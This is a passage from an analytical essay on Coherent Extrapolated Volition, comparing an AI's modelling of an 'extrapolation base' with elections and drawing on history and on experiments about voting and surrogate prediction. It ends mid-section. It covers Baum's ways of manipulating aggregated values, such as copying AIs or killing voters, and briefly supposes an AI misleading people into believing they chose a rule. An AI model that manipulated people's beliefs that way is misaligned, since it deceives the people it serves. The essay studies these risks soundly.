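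Cederborg argues more broadly in both posts that any AI that does what a group wants, which he calls a "Group AI", is dangerous to individuals, however its designers combine people's wishes. Steve should care most about the AI's goals for him, but in a base of billions he has almost no influence over them.

In the later post, Cederborg illustrates the point with Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles. Everyone else wants Dave to become someone who doesn't, and they feel as strongly about it as he does. Only Dave minds the AI changing his personality, and nobody cares about autonomy as such. An AI that did what the group wanted would change Dave, but one that gave him a meaningful say over wishes that concern him would leave him alone. He concludes that no AI can both serve the group and guarantee everyone such a say.

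Cederborg thinks people miss this because they imagine that a group has a will of its own, which would object if the AI hurt its members. He compares the mistake to assuming that whatever is good for a man called Gregg must be good for his cells. Gregg might want the AI to upload his mind to a computer and destroy his body, which would kill every cell. In Cederborg's view, a group of people who disagree about how to settle disagreements has no will until someone chooses a rule for combining its members' wills, and different rules produce different results.

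The case of Dave supports a narrower conclusion than the one Cederborg draws. It shows that serving a group doesn't guarantee protection for each member, but not that the group is likely to want a member harmed. Most people don't want to change a stranger's habits, and many would object strongly to an AI that rewrote someone's personality. Cederborg removes those objections by assumption. Dave also has very little influence over laws about knuckle-cracking as a voter in a large country. He is safer there mainly because he has rights, and because no government can yet alter his personality without side effects. Both comparisons suggest that a base needs protected rights at least as much as an electorate does.

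Readers of the 2025 post raised other objections. Seth Herd thinks developers are much more likely to build an AI that follows instructions, partly because they would rather it serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg replies that such an AI could be followed by one that serves a group, and notes that Arbital's plan for CEV already starts with a more limited system. Another commenter argues that anyone who combines thousands of people's values must make moral choices about how to do it, so the result mostly reflects the designer's idea of what is good.

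A longer exchange concerned a possible safeguard that would allow only changes that leave nobody worse off by their own standards. Such a change is a Pareto improvement if it also makes somebody better off. One commenter imagined nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes. Each heretic wants cake and no torture. The fanatic wants cake for himself and counts each cake a heretic gets as a loss. If he gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1. The split is unfair, but everyone is better off and nobody is tortured.

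Cederborg answered with the example of a person no cake can satisfy, who thinks that any world run by an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse than a world with no such AI. If even one heretic objects to punishment, no action by the AI is better for both of them than not having built it. The commenter agreed, and suggested comparing the AI's actions with a world where the AI exists but does nothing. Cederborg replied that somebody might object only to an AI that acts. He is probably right that a rule requiring everyone's agreement would fail among billions of people, since one stubborn objector is enough to block it. That is a reason to limit which objections count, as rights do. The commenter eventually made a similar suggestion, that the AI could ignore wishes for other people to suffer.

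### Misreporting and manipulation

Voters can gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose four voters support B, four support C, and a ninth likes A best but prefers B to C. If she votes honestly, B and C tie, but if she votes for B, B wins. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to every rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options could win and voters may rank them in any order, then either the same voter always gets her way or someone will sometimes do better by ranking the options dishonestly.

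A modelled person casts no ballot, so she has nothing to misreport. If the AI reads her wishes accurately, it will know that she prefers A and how much she would mind getting C. It would also know whether a man who threatened to torture everyone was bluffing. But she could still try to change her real wishes before the AI reads them. In a base that gives strong wishes more weight, members of a political movement would have a reason to encourage one another to become fanatical, whereas an election counts a fanatic's ballot the same as any other.

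Other people can also change the result. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, looks for ways to do it, as a security tester would. He defines manipulation broadly, as anything a person does to shift society's combined values in a direction that person prefers. In some of his examples, a company could exploit the design by including only its allies or asking people loaded questions, but other examples work even when the design looks perfectly fair.

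In the council example, the full count was 55 for B and 45 for A. If everyone planned to vote, A's supporters could win an election by keeping 11 of B's supporters at home, perhaps by telling them the wrong polling day. This would not work with a base, because the AI would still count the people who stayed home. A's supporters would have to do something more drastic to change the AI's result.

- They could persuade, bribe or indoctrinate six of B's supporters, which would make the count 51 to 49 for A.
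- They could add 11 new members who prefer A, which would make it 56 to 55.
- They could kill 11 of B's supporters, which would make it 45 to 44.

Idealisation gives the target some protection against efforts to change people's minds. If propaganda has convinced people of something false, extrapolating what they would want if they "knew more" should undo much of the effect. It might not undo twenty years of schooling that had changed what people cared about, and the designers would have to specify which changes the AI should reverse. Baum does not think it should reverse all of them, because teaching ethics also changes people's values.

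Adding human members takes years, though Baum notes that governments have used birth policies and forced sterilisation to change the make-up of their populations. Adding AI members could take minutes, so if the base includes AIs, someone could copy one that prefers A until the copies outnumber humanity. Limiting the base to living humans avoids this danger but might be unjust if some AIs have interests of their own.

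In Baum's most alarming case, one country spends its money on AI research and prepares to launch a system that will follow the values of everyone alive. Another spends its money on weapons and kills the first country's population before the launch, so the AI follows the values of the survivors. Governments rarely kill on that scale over a disagreement, but they would gain much more from controlling a supreme AI than from winning an election. Designers could reduce the incentive to kill by including everyone who was alive on some earlier date, but this would include some people who have since died, which Arbital prefers not to do.

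### Standing, measurement and aggregation

In his earlier paper, Baum divides the design of any system that follows a group's values into three choices, and elections require all three.

| Choice | In an election | In an extrapolation base |
|---|---|---|
| Standing: whose values count? | Rules about age, citizenship and criminal convictions | All living humans, or perhaps animals, future people or AIs too |
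| Measurement: how does the system find out what each member wants? | A ballot | A model, and the idealisation applied to it |
| Aggregation: how does it combine the answers? | First past the post or ranked choice, with or without districts | Equal or unequal weights, a scale for strength, and a bargaining rule |

In the council example, everyone has standing, but the election fails to measure what 40 people want. Bob and the spiteful member gain their power through aggregation.

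The two systems differ most in measurement, where designers have a lot of discretion. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car designed to copy her driving would speed, whereas one designed to follow her view of how she ought to drive would save energy. Either design could be described as following her values. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6 per cent, which makes the future matter more than the present, to infinity, which makes it not matter at all. Much of the variation seems to come from the researchers' methods.

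Idealisation doesn't settle which method is right, and Baum doubts that it always improves people's values. The philosopher David Benatar concluded, after careful reasoning, that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum guesses that Benatar didn't want extinction before he thought about it. One philosopher is weak evidence about everyone else, and Benatar may be right. But designers who tell an AI to act on people's considered views are taking a risk, because they don't know where that thinking will lead.

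Baum says designers can't avoid these choices by trying to "let the AI figure it out". The AI can't determine what the group thinks about standing until it has a definition of the group, and it can't combine the members' views without a rule for doing so. CEV can later rewrite its own rules, but the original rules determine the new ones.

Suppose the 100 people in the council example must also decide whether the council should count only those who vote or model everyone. If each person backs the method that makes their favourite plan win, and the same 60 vote, they will decide by 35 to 25 to keep counting only voters. If an AI models all 100, the result will be 55 to 45 for modelling everyone. Each method produces a majority for itself, so the designers can't determine which to start with by asking the people.

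The starting point would matter less if some people cared more about the method than about the plan. If six of A's 35 voters thought everybody should count, even though they would lose as a result, the voters would choose modelling by 31 to 29. Baum mentions that men in the United States voted to enfranchise women, so existing members sometimes widen the group. But the designers would still have decided to put the question to a majority vote, and with a two-thirds rule the same 31 people would have lost.

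## Historical evidence on people represented without a vote

An AI that followed CEV would look after people who had never voted for it, and rulers have often claimed to do the same. Eighteenth-century British politicians called this virtual representation, the doctrine that a legislature represents people without a vote if its members share their interests or understand those interests well enough to protect them. Parvu (2010), in *The Avatars of virtual representation*, finds that modern versions drop some of the older theory but still lack any electoral connection between representatives and the people they stand for. An AI that had modelled people's volitions would also lack this connection.

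### The Stamp Act

In 1765 Parliament taxed newspapers, legal documents and other printed paper in the American colonies. The colonists elected no members of Parliament, and they claimed the right of all British subjects to pay only taxes their representatives had agreed to. Thomas Whately, a Treasury official who had helped draft the tax, accepted that they had this right but replied in *The Regulations Lately Made Concerning the Colonies* that they did have representatives.

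Whately's argument in *The Regulations Lately Made* starts from his estimate that nine tenths of the people in Britain had no vote. Women could not vote, however much land they owned, and neither could the people of Manchester and Birmingham, towns he thought larger than any in the colonies. Old Sarum, an almost deserted hill, elected two members. Yet Parliament taxed Manchester, and nobody said that it did so without consent. Whately argued that each member represents all the commons and ought to put their general interest ahead of his own borough's. He concluded that the colonists were in the same position as everyone else, since "none are actually, all are virtually represented".

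This argument would work just as well if ten men chose the entire House of Commons. Whately says what members ought to do for people who can't vote, but not why they would do it.

In *Considerations on the Propriety of Imposing Taxes in the British Colonies* (1765), the Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany accepted that a Manchester merchant without a vote had some protection. The merchant might gain a vote by buying the right kind of property, and some of his neighbours and relations already had one. Above all, a tax that ruined him would also hurt voters and members of Parliament. Dulany argued that this reasoning did not apply to America.

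A colonist had none of this protection. However much land he owned, he could not vote without moving to Britain, because voters had to appear in person. A tax that applied only in America might cost English voters nothing, and it might even be popular in England if people expected it to reduce their own taxes. Dulany agreed that ruining the colonies would eventually hurt Britain too, but he thought few voters would follow the long chain of consequences needed to see this.

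Dulany thus turned a vague doctrine into a test of whether the rulers and their voters would suffer from the harm they did to others. The test is still useful for any group said to have virtual representatives.

Dulany also had a complaint that didn't depend on how Parliament would treat the colonists. The Commons had made the king a gift of American property, and Dulany thought it plainly unjust to give away someone else's property without the owner's consent. He cited a precedent from the reign of Edward III, when the king wanted help from English people who owned land in Ireland. Some of them were women, and the king told them to send deputies who could consent on their behalf. These women would have had only virtual representatives for a general tax, but the king had to ask them when the burden fell on them in particular.

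### Burke's condition

Nearly thirty years later, the same doctrine came up in Ireland. An act of 1728 had taken the vote from Catholics, who outnumbered Protestants by about three to one. Sir Hercules Langrishe, a member of the Irish Parliament, held that Catholics should enjoy everything under the state without being part of it. Edmund Burke disagreed in *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland* (1792), although he was no democrat and thought virtual representation was often good.

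In the letter reprinted in his *Miscellaneous Writings*, Burke defines virtual representatives as people who act in the name of others who did not choose them, but whose interests they share and with whose feelings and desires they sympathize. He thought this could be better than actual representation, because people may choose the wrong man, while common interest and sentiment seldom go wrong. Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for giving Fred the box that contains the diamond instead of the box he asked for. But Burke added that virtual representation cannot last long or be relied on without "a substratum in the actual", meaning that some members of the group must really have votes.

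Burke's reasons for this condition were practical. Thousands of Protestants had never talked to a Catholic except a servant, a gardener's workman or someone they asked for directions. He remembered an otherwise good man who advertised for a Protestant blacksmith. People kept so far apart could hardly sympathize with each other. Burke expected that if candidates had to ask Catholics for votes, the two groups would at least become acquainted and feel some obligation to each other.

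Burke also described what happened when candidates did not need Catholics. In parts of Ireland between 1761 and 1766, the authorities treated local disturbances as conspiracies against the state to cast suspicion on respectable Catholics as well as poor ones. He said this happened because candidates "neither loved, nor respected, nor feared" them.

Lacking a vote also hurt Catholics in ways that didn't depend on what Parliament did. After a law of 1768 made elections more frequent, some landlords refused to let land to Catholics, because a tenant without a vote was no use to them in an election. Shopkeepers and publicans who couldn't vote suffered similarly. Being in an extrapolation base could not give anyone the advantage Protestant tenants had, because a landlord gains nothing from a tenant whose wishes an AI has already counted. But Catholics would not be worse off for lacking this advantage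 if nobody had it.

Burke detested the idea of one vote per head and wanted only some Catholics to have a share in elections. The rest would presumably have relied on those who could vote. The following year, the Irish Parliament gave the vote to Catholics with enough property.

Whether CEV fails Burke's condition depends on why the condition matters. If actual votes matter because they make rulers get to know people and care about them, an AI built to do both might not need votes. But it does need them if they matter as evidence that rulers still know and care, and under CEV there would be no votes until the planned switch to direct voting.

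### Wives, daughters and James Mill

In the early nineteenth century, the philosopher James Mill used a version of the doctrine to argue for a smaller electorate. In a passage reprinted by Liberty Fund, he wrote that people whose interests are indisputably included in those of other people "may be struck off without inconvenience". He gave the example of children, whose parents would protect them. He thought the same of women, because he believed almost all of them had a father or husband who shared their interests.

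Two Irish-born socialists, Anna Doyle Wheeler and William Thompson, replied in *Appeal of One Half the Human Race, Women*. *Feminist Political Theory without Apology* (2020) dates Mill's claim to 1820 and treats the reply as the work of both, though the 1825 title page has only Thompson's name. Thompson begins with Mill's own case for representative government, which is that people need protection from their rulers because everyone wants power over others for selfish purposes. Thompson argues that if men are an exception when they deal with women, Mill's law of human nature fails for half of humanity, and for three quarters once he adds children. If men are not an exception, women need the same protection from men as men need from a king. Mill can't easily answer this, because his case for representative government assumes that everyone is selfish, while his case for excluding women assumes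 that men are not selfish at home.

The rest of the book is organised around three questions.

1. Do men's interests in fact include women's? Thompson and Wheeler consider women with no husband or father, then adult daughters, then wives.
2. If they do, is that a reason to deprive either sex of rights?
3. Can women be sure of an equal chance of happiness without equal civil and political rights?

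Wives seem to be Mill's best case, because a couple usually share a house and an income, but in Thompson's day the husband controlled that income. Thompson calls the marriage of his time domestic slavery, since the law let a husband decide how comfortably his wife lived and whether she could go out.

The question about depriving either sex of rights goes further because it challenges Mill's conclusion even if his facts are right. If a husband and wife have exactly the same interests, she could vote for both of them as well as he could, so their shared interests can't explain why Mill excludes women rather than men. The book considers the case for letting only women vote alongside the case for letting only men vote. Mill needs another reason for choosing men, which would probably be that men are better at politics or entitled to rule.

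In a letter to Wheeler at the front of the book, Thompson says that the ideas were hers, that she wrote a few of the pages, and that he is otherwise her "interpreter" and scribe. He had put off writing because he wanted a woman to have the honour of making the case. He also admits that he could not feel as she did, having had the luck to be born a man. He was certainly on her side and said he knew her opinions thoroughly, but he still thought it would have been better if she had spoken for herself.

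### Three objections to a virtual representative

These critics objected to virtual representation for three reasons, which they often mixed together. A representative may misjudge what people need, as a Protestant might if he had met Catholics only as servants. He may know what they need but have no motive to provide it, which was Dulany's main worry about English voters. Or he may wrong people by deciding for them, even if he decides correctly. Burke made this last objection when he remarked that mild masters are "masters still", as did Dulany when he complained about giving away other people's property.

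An AI that models everyone accurately and is loyal to them would know what they want and act on it, so the objections about misjudgement and motive would no longer apply. But people could still object that it decides for them, and greater accuracy would not answer that objection.

It is much easier to assume that someone's interests are accurately represented than to recognise when they are. James Mill thought men's interests indisputably included women's, but within a few years Wheeler and Thompson published a book arguing against this. Even an accurate model of an oppressed person might include wishes that her oppression produced. Thompson complains that a woman's position teaches her the submissive tricks of a slave. If an AI had modelled an English wife in 1825, it might have found that she sincerely wanted her husband to make all the decisions. Whether idealisation removed that wish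 would depend on how far the designers had told the AI to undo the effects of her upbringing.

The AI's loyalty would also depend on the goal its builders gave it, not on shared interests. It pays no taxes and is not harmed when people are, so it fails Dulany's test of sharing the harm. A well-specified goal might still be more reliable than shared interests, which can diverge when circumstances change. Shared interests protected the merchant in Manchester only from taxes that also fell on voters, but if the builders got the goal wrong, people would not have even that protection.

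History provides little evidence about the remaining objection, because no actual virtual representative is known to have been both accurate and loyal, so nobody has had the chance to object to one purely on principle. Suppose Parliament had charged the colonists exactly what their own assemblies would have charged, and had spent the money in the same way. A colonist who cared only about money would have had no complaint. Others would still have said that the decision was theirs to make, but they might have objected partly because they feared that next year's tax would be worse. Dulany warned that if Parliament could intervene where the colonial assemblies were able to act, it could intervene in everything.

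CEV also uses virtual representation, since animals outside the base depend on the people inside it who care about them. Mill offered women the same arrangement, and all three objections apply to CEV's version too, because the representatives are still people, even if idealised. By Dulany's test, a baby outside the base would be safer than a hen, because harming the baby would nearly always hurt its parents, whose volitions count. Harming the hen might hurt nobody in the base, and might even benefit people there by making eggs cheaper.

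### Women's suffrage and child deaths

Researchers can test Mill's claim by checking whether policy changes when women gain the vote. Suppose 100 husbands vote 60 to 40 against paying for a public nurse. If every wife shares her husband's interests and votes as he does, giving women the vote makes the result 120 to 80 against, and the policy stays the same. But if 30 of the opponents' wives want the nurse, and all the other wives agree with their husbands, the proposal passes by 110 to 90. So if policy changes when women gain the vote, men had probably not been voting as their wives would have.

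Grant Miller (not the Miller who writes about the boundary problem) looked for such a change in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008). American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920, and Miller compared these dates with sudden changes in the trends in legislators' votes, public spending and child deaths. He found that legislators changed their behaviour immediately after suffrage laws, and that local spending on public health rose sharply. The money helped to pay for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide.

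States did not adopt women's suffrage at random times, which makes its effect harder to isolate. A state where women already had influence might both pass a suffrage law early and spend more on health. But that influence would normally produce gradual change, so the sudden breaks are fairly good evidence that suffrage mattered. Deaths also fell mainly from infectious diseases that better hygiene prevents, as one would expect if the campaigns were responsible. However, many other reforms happened in the same period. Statewide averages also can't show whose children survived, which matters because most Black women in the South still could not vote after 1920.

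The result counts against Mill, which is slightly surprising because men and women shared the interest at stake. Fathers also wanted their children to live, but men's votes had still not secured the spending. Perhaps men cared less about it, or knew less about what a sick child needed.

This evidence also complicates the case against virtual representation, because the children whose lives were saved gained no vote. They did better once their mothers, and not only their fathers, could vote. Mill was therefore right that adults can protect children, though he was wrong to think fathers were enough.

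### The Voting Rights Act and state money

Many southern states required people to pass a literacy test before registering to vote, and officials used these tests to exclude Black citizens. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended the tests in seven of the eleven southern states. According to NBER's *Valuing the Vote* (2012), a short summary of a working paper, fewer than 8 per cent of Black people in Mississippi were registered just before the Act. By 1967, more than 50 per cent of Black people were registered in every southern state.

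In the working paper *Valuing the Vote* (2012), the economists Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington studied whether public money followed the votes, by looking at which counties received the revenue that states pass on. The 2014 version of the paper describes the method as a triple difference over twenty years.

1. In a state that lost its literacy test, transfers to a county with many Black residents rise by 30 per cent, and transfers to a mostly white county rise by 20 per cent. The gap is 10 points.
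2. In a southern state that had no test, the same two kinds of county gain 24 and 20 per cent. The gap is 4 points.
3. Whatever produced the gap of 4 was probably at work in both states, so the method credits the end of the test with 10 − 4 = 6 points.

Cascio and Washington found that, where the tests had ended, turnout and transfers both rose more in counties with larger Black populations than in comparable counties elsewhere. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) reports that transfers per person rose by an extra 0.57 per cent for each percentage point of Black population, and by 16.4 per cent overall. Since 16.4 is about 29 times 0.57, the overall figure seems to describe a county where about 29 per cent of residents were Black, compared with one where none were. In the 2012 paper, the elasticity of transfers with respect to turnout is roughly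 one, so a county whose turnout rose by 10 per cent could expect about 10 per cent more money.

The triple difference removes the effects of anything that changed all southern counties alike, or that changed heavily Black counties equally in both groups of states, but not of changes that happened only in heavily Black counties in the states that lost their tests. Those states had often resisted civil rights hardest, and after 1965 they faced federal pressure on schools and hiring as well as on voting. The transfers also went to counties rather than directly to Black residents, and white officials who ran a county could have spent most of the money on white neighbourhoods.

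Later work suggests that at least some of the benefit reached Black people directly. Equitable Growth's *Voting rights equal economic progress* reports that the Act raised Black workers' wages and narrowed the wage gap with white workers. It considers public jobs, private jobs and the enforcement of anti-discrimination laws as possible ways the Act did this.

### Voting machines in Brazil

In both American cases, the law barred people from voting until it changed. In Brazil, poor people already had the right to vote, but to vote for a state legislator they had to write the candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. Many could barely read or write, and officials threw out a large share of their ballots as invalid. Electronic machines, introduced in the 1990s, let voters press numbers on a keypad and check the candidate's photograph.

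The economist Thomas Fujiwara studied Brazil's switch from paper ballots to electronic voting machines in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015). In the 1998 election, a few states used the machines everywhere, but elsewhere only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters did. A town with 41,000 voters is much like one with 40,000, so a sudden difference between towns on either side of the cutoff is probably due to the machines. Fujiwara found that the machines kept votes equal to more than a tenth of turnout from being lost, mostly those of less educated people.

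State governments pay for much of Brazil's health care, so he could not measure the effect on spending by comparing towns. He compared states instead. Those with more of their voters in large municipalities gained more valid votes in 1998, and the rest caught up in 2002, when everyone used the machines. As valid votes rose in each group of states, so did health care's share of the state budget, by roughly 3 percentage points from about a tenth. Less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, while better educated mothers saw no such change.

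The comparison between towns is among the most convincing evidence on elections. The health figures are less certain because Brazil has only 27 states, including the federal district, and something else could have changed in the same states at the same times. The pattern among mothers makes a coincidence less likely, since most general improvements in health care would have helped educated mothers too.

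A good model of these voters would have corrected the same fault as the machines. Officials threw out ballots with misspelled names even though the voters had definite wishes, and an AI would have found those wishes without needing the ballots. But better information doesn't fully explain Fujiwara's result. Politicians surely knew before 1998 that poor women needed doctors, yet they spent more on doctors when poor people's votes started to count.

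### Politicians' incentives

The same explanation fits all three studies. Politicians who want to win have more reason to please people once those people's votes can help to defeat them. American legislators responded quickly after women gained the vote, which supports this explanation, because legislators who were waiting to learn what women wanted would probably have reacted more slowly. Newly enfranchised people may also have organised, lobbied and elected candidates from their own group. The studies do not fully separate the effects of these activities from the effect of politicians' fear of losing, but all of these effects depend on something that voters do.

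An AI that follows CEV doesn't face re-election, so we can't infer how it would treat people who can't vote from the governor who ignored Black Mississippians in 1960. Nor can we determine from the studies whether it would treat them better or worse than an elected government does. Testing this would require a decision-maker who served people reliably without an electoral incentive, to see whether giving those people votes still changed anything. If the AI already gave everyone's wishes their proper weight, adding votes might not change policy, or might even make it worse.

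The evidence applies more directly to the builders before launch, who are human and answer mostly to funders, employers and governments. Legislators who meant no particular harm to children still underfunded health campaigns until mothers could vote. When builders choose the extrapolation base or decide which idealisations to use, they might similarly neglect people who have no influence over them. This is only an analogy, since builders do not run for election and may care more about strangers than a state legislator in 1910 did.

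None of the studies measures what a vote is worth apart from its results. Miller counted deaths, Cascio and Washington counted money transferred to counties, and Fujiwara counted money and underweight babies in Brazil. Suppose a Black woman in Mississippi registered in 1966 and her county then received no more money than before. The study of transfers would record no gain for her. She might still say she had gained something, because officials could no longer turn her away from the polling station as if the government were none of her business. Data on transfers couldn't show whether she was right.

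## Experiments on taking part and on predicting people's choices

In a laboratory, researchers can give two groups the same result but let only one take part in reaching it, which no study of county budgets can do. Other researchers test how well a relative, a statistical model or a chatbot predicts what a particular person would choose. If taking part were worth nothing in itself and the predictions were excellent, a place in an extrapolation base would be about as good as a vote. So far, predictions of individuals' choices have been mediocre. The evidence on whether taking part has value in itself is positive overall but patchy.

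### Being heard too late to matter

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) had an experimenter set 179 undergraduates a goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion before he set the goal, so they might have influenced him. Others could speak only afterwards, when they could no longer change it. The rest had no chance to speak.

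Students who spoke before the goal was set rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke after it was set still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. The hope of influencing the goal can't explain this second difference, so people seem to value being heard partly for its own sake.

Builders of a CEV system could add a complaints line, and Marta would probably feel better treated if someone listened to her, even if the AI never changed anything as a result. But the students rated how fair the procedure felt, and a hearing that cannot affect anything may feel fair and still be a sham. People may also tire of it. Psychologists who study procedures describe a "frustration effect", in which people who speak up and keep getting the same bad result can end up angrier than if nobody had asked them.

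An extrapolation gives Marta neither kind of hearing, because the AI has her opinion without her having expressed it to anybody. To test how people feel about this, the experiment would have needed another group, whose members learned that a computer had accurately predicted their opinions and that the experimenter had considered those opinions before setting the goal.

### The same rule, chosen or imposed

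How people behave may be better evidence than how they rate a procedure. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested whether people respond differently to a rule when they have chosen it. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. For ten rounds, each student played a prisoner's dilemma with a randomly chosen member of her group. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10. Each player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the other did, and by the tenth round only 7 per cent cooperated.

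The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine cut the defector's earnings from 60 points to 48, so a student whose partner cooperated now earned more by cooperating, but one whose partner defected still earned more by defecting. If p is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 50p + 10(1 − p) on average and defecting earns 48p + 40(1 − p). Cooperating earns more only if p is above 30/32, so even with the fine a student had to be about 94 per cent sure that her partner would cooperate.

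In some groups the computer followed the majority. In others it ignored the votes and decided at random whether to introduce the fine. The students learned which of these had happened, but not exactly how the others had voted. The table shows how many of the students who played with the fine cooperated in the next round.

| | The group's vote introduced the fine | The computer introduced it |
|---|---|---|
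| Students who voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Students who voted against it | 41% | 42% |

Everyone in the top row wanted the fine and got it. Those whose fine came from the computer are the experiment's closest match to people whose wishes an AI has satisfied without asking them to decide. They were much less willing to cooperate than those whose fine came from the vote. The comparison is loose, because the computer picked at random rather than to satisfy anyone, and because these students had voted and then saw that their votes didn't count. Among students who voted for the fine but didn't get it, about 24 per cent cooperated whether or not the computer had followed the votes.

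Dal Bó and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the original difference to the information a vote gives about other members. A student whose group has chosen the fine can infer that at least some of the others wanted it, and may trust them more. To test this explanation, the researchers ran further sessions with 148 students in 2009. In these sessions the computer imposed the fine on most groups and told some of them that at least two members had voted for it. Among supporters of the fine who heard this, 62.5 per cent cooperated, well short of the earlier 82 per cent.

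The result is weaker when whole groups are compared. The fairest comparison is between groups whose votes split two to two, since these presumably contained similar people, but only 11 of them played with the fine. Over the last ten rounds, members cooperated 52 per cent of the time when they thought the group had chosen the fine and 44 per cent when they knew the computer had. With so few groups, chance could easily explain the gap. The computer had picked the fine in all 11, because it also broke ties, but the students weren't told this. If the gap is real, merely believing they chose a rule makes people cooperate more, and an AI could produce the same benefit by misleading them.

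### When voting makes no difference

Comparing voters with non-voters can easily exaggerate the effect of voting. Groups that choose a fine contain more people who like fines, and these people may cooperate more anyway. In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) simulated experiments in which voting had no effect on behaviour, and a straightforward comparison still wrongly showed an effect about 85 per cent of the time.

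They correct for this by weighting each kind of voter by their share of everyone in the experiment. At Brown, 76 per cent of students in groups that had chosen the fine supported it, compared with 53 per cent of all students. Weighting by the 53 per cent share puts cooperation under the chosen fine at 0.53 × 82 + 0.47 × 41, or about 63 per cent, down from 72 per cent unadjusted. Cooperation under the imposed fine was 50 per cent, so the adjustment shrinks the gap from 22 points to about 13.

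The same paper reports a new experiment in which the effect didn't appear. Students added up sets of five two-digit numbers, first for a fixed payment and then, in some groups, for a payment per correct answer. They performed no differently when the group had voted for the new payment than when the computer had chosen it. Here each student's earnings depended only on her own work, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma she had to trust someone else. The researchers suggest that voting may matter only when people depend on one another in this way.

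Another experiment with paid work slightly complicates that explanation. In *Disincentives from Redistribution*, Sausgruber, Sonntag and Tyran found that taxing people's earnings and sharing out the money discouraged work much less when people had voted for the tax than when the experimenters imposed it. People also worked individually in this experiment, but the tax moved money between them, so the voters may have cared more about whether it was legitimate.

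The experiments do not settle whether people cooperate more under rules they have chosen. In *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, Markussen and Tyran (2023) review experiments that compare chosen rules with imposed ones. They list about two dozen papers that found more cooperation under chosen rules or leaders, and about 16 with mixed, null or negative results. This count shows little about the size of the effect, and journals may be more willing to publish positive findings. Among the exceptions, one team repeated a Swiss experiment in China and found the opposite result, with people cooperating more when the experimenters imposed the rule. Another experiment, by Carlo Gallier, found that voting made supporters of a rule cooperate more and the people they outvoted cooperate less, by about as much.

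Group size may also matter. According to Markussen and Tyran, one study found a much stronger effect in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, and little is known about large electorates. CEV would cover about eight billion people. The effect might be weaker at that scale, partly because members of a small group can infer something from a vote about how the voter will behave, and they can infer less as the group grows.

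Even where people cooperate more under a rule they chose, a supreme AI could enforce its rules without their help. The results for outvoted people in Gallier's experiment also suggest a possible advantage of extrapolation. Someone whose wishes were outweighed in the AI's calculation may never learn of it, so she has less reason to feel defeated. It is doubtful that this is kinder than an honest count.

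People react badly when somebody interferes with a vote. *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance* (Apffelstaedt and Freundt, 2022) reports an online experiment in which participants shared out income under rules that a majority had elected. Those who had experienced vote buying, or had seen voters shut out, were less willing to follow the rules. A base that included Ines's neighbours but not her might cause similar resentment. But everybody in the experiment expected an election, and people who had never been promised one might react less strongly.

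### Paying to keep a decision

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents a method for measuring the monetary value people place on making a decision themselves. A participant could make a decision that affected her earnings and another person's, or hand it over to the other person. The researchers found the point at which she was only just willing to hand it over. Later they offered her the same chances of the same payments as lotteries, with no decision attached.

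Suppose she values the lottery from deciding for herself at 100 points and the lottery from handing over the decision at 117. She had treated the two as equally good when one of them came with the decision, so keeping the decision must have been worth 17 points to her. The average in the experiment was about 17 per cent, and a large majority of participants valued the decision beyond what it earned them.

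In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) report the same preference in later experiments in France and Japan. They considered whether people want to be independent of others, to have power over them, or to rely on themselves, and found that only self-reliance mattered significantly. Someone who wants to rely on herself has much the same reason to mind a machine deciding for her as to mind a neighbour doing it. If people had mainly wanted to keep others out of their affairs, they might not have minded an AI with no aims of its own.

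This result fits Enoch's example of his daughter passing him the salt better than it fits elections. The participants had complete control over a decision, whereas a voter has a tiny share of one, and people who would pay 17 per cent for complete control might pay almost nothing for a vote. The money at stake was also small enough to lose without much regret.

An AI following CEV might respect this preference, or it might treat it as a mistake because people knowingly gave up money for it, and remove it when idealising what they want. The experiment can't show which is right, but it does show that an AI that tracked only what people earn would miss something most of them value.

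### Relatives who guess for patients

When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have wanted. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies of how accurately surrogates answer. In these studies, patients who could still speak for themselves said which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses, and their relatives or other surrogates separately guessed their answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and nearly 20,000 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time.

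Surrogates predict patients' choices better than a coin toss would, but perhaps no better than a stranger could. If 70 per cent of patients want a certain treatment, a stranger who says yes for all of them will be right 70 per cent of the time. Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them beforehand. Some errors occur because patients change their minds, so even a surrogate who knew exactly what a patient wanted last month could be wrong today.

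These studies make it harder to rely on people inside the extrapolation base to protect those outside it. Even a husband who has lived with his wife for thirty years, loves her and knows he is answering for her gets about a third of her choices wrong. A man casting a vote has much less incentive to guess his wife's wishes carefully, yet James Mill thought men could safely vote for their wives.

### Predicting patients from data

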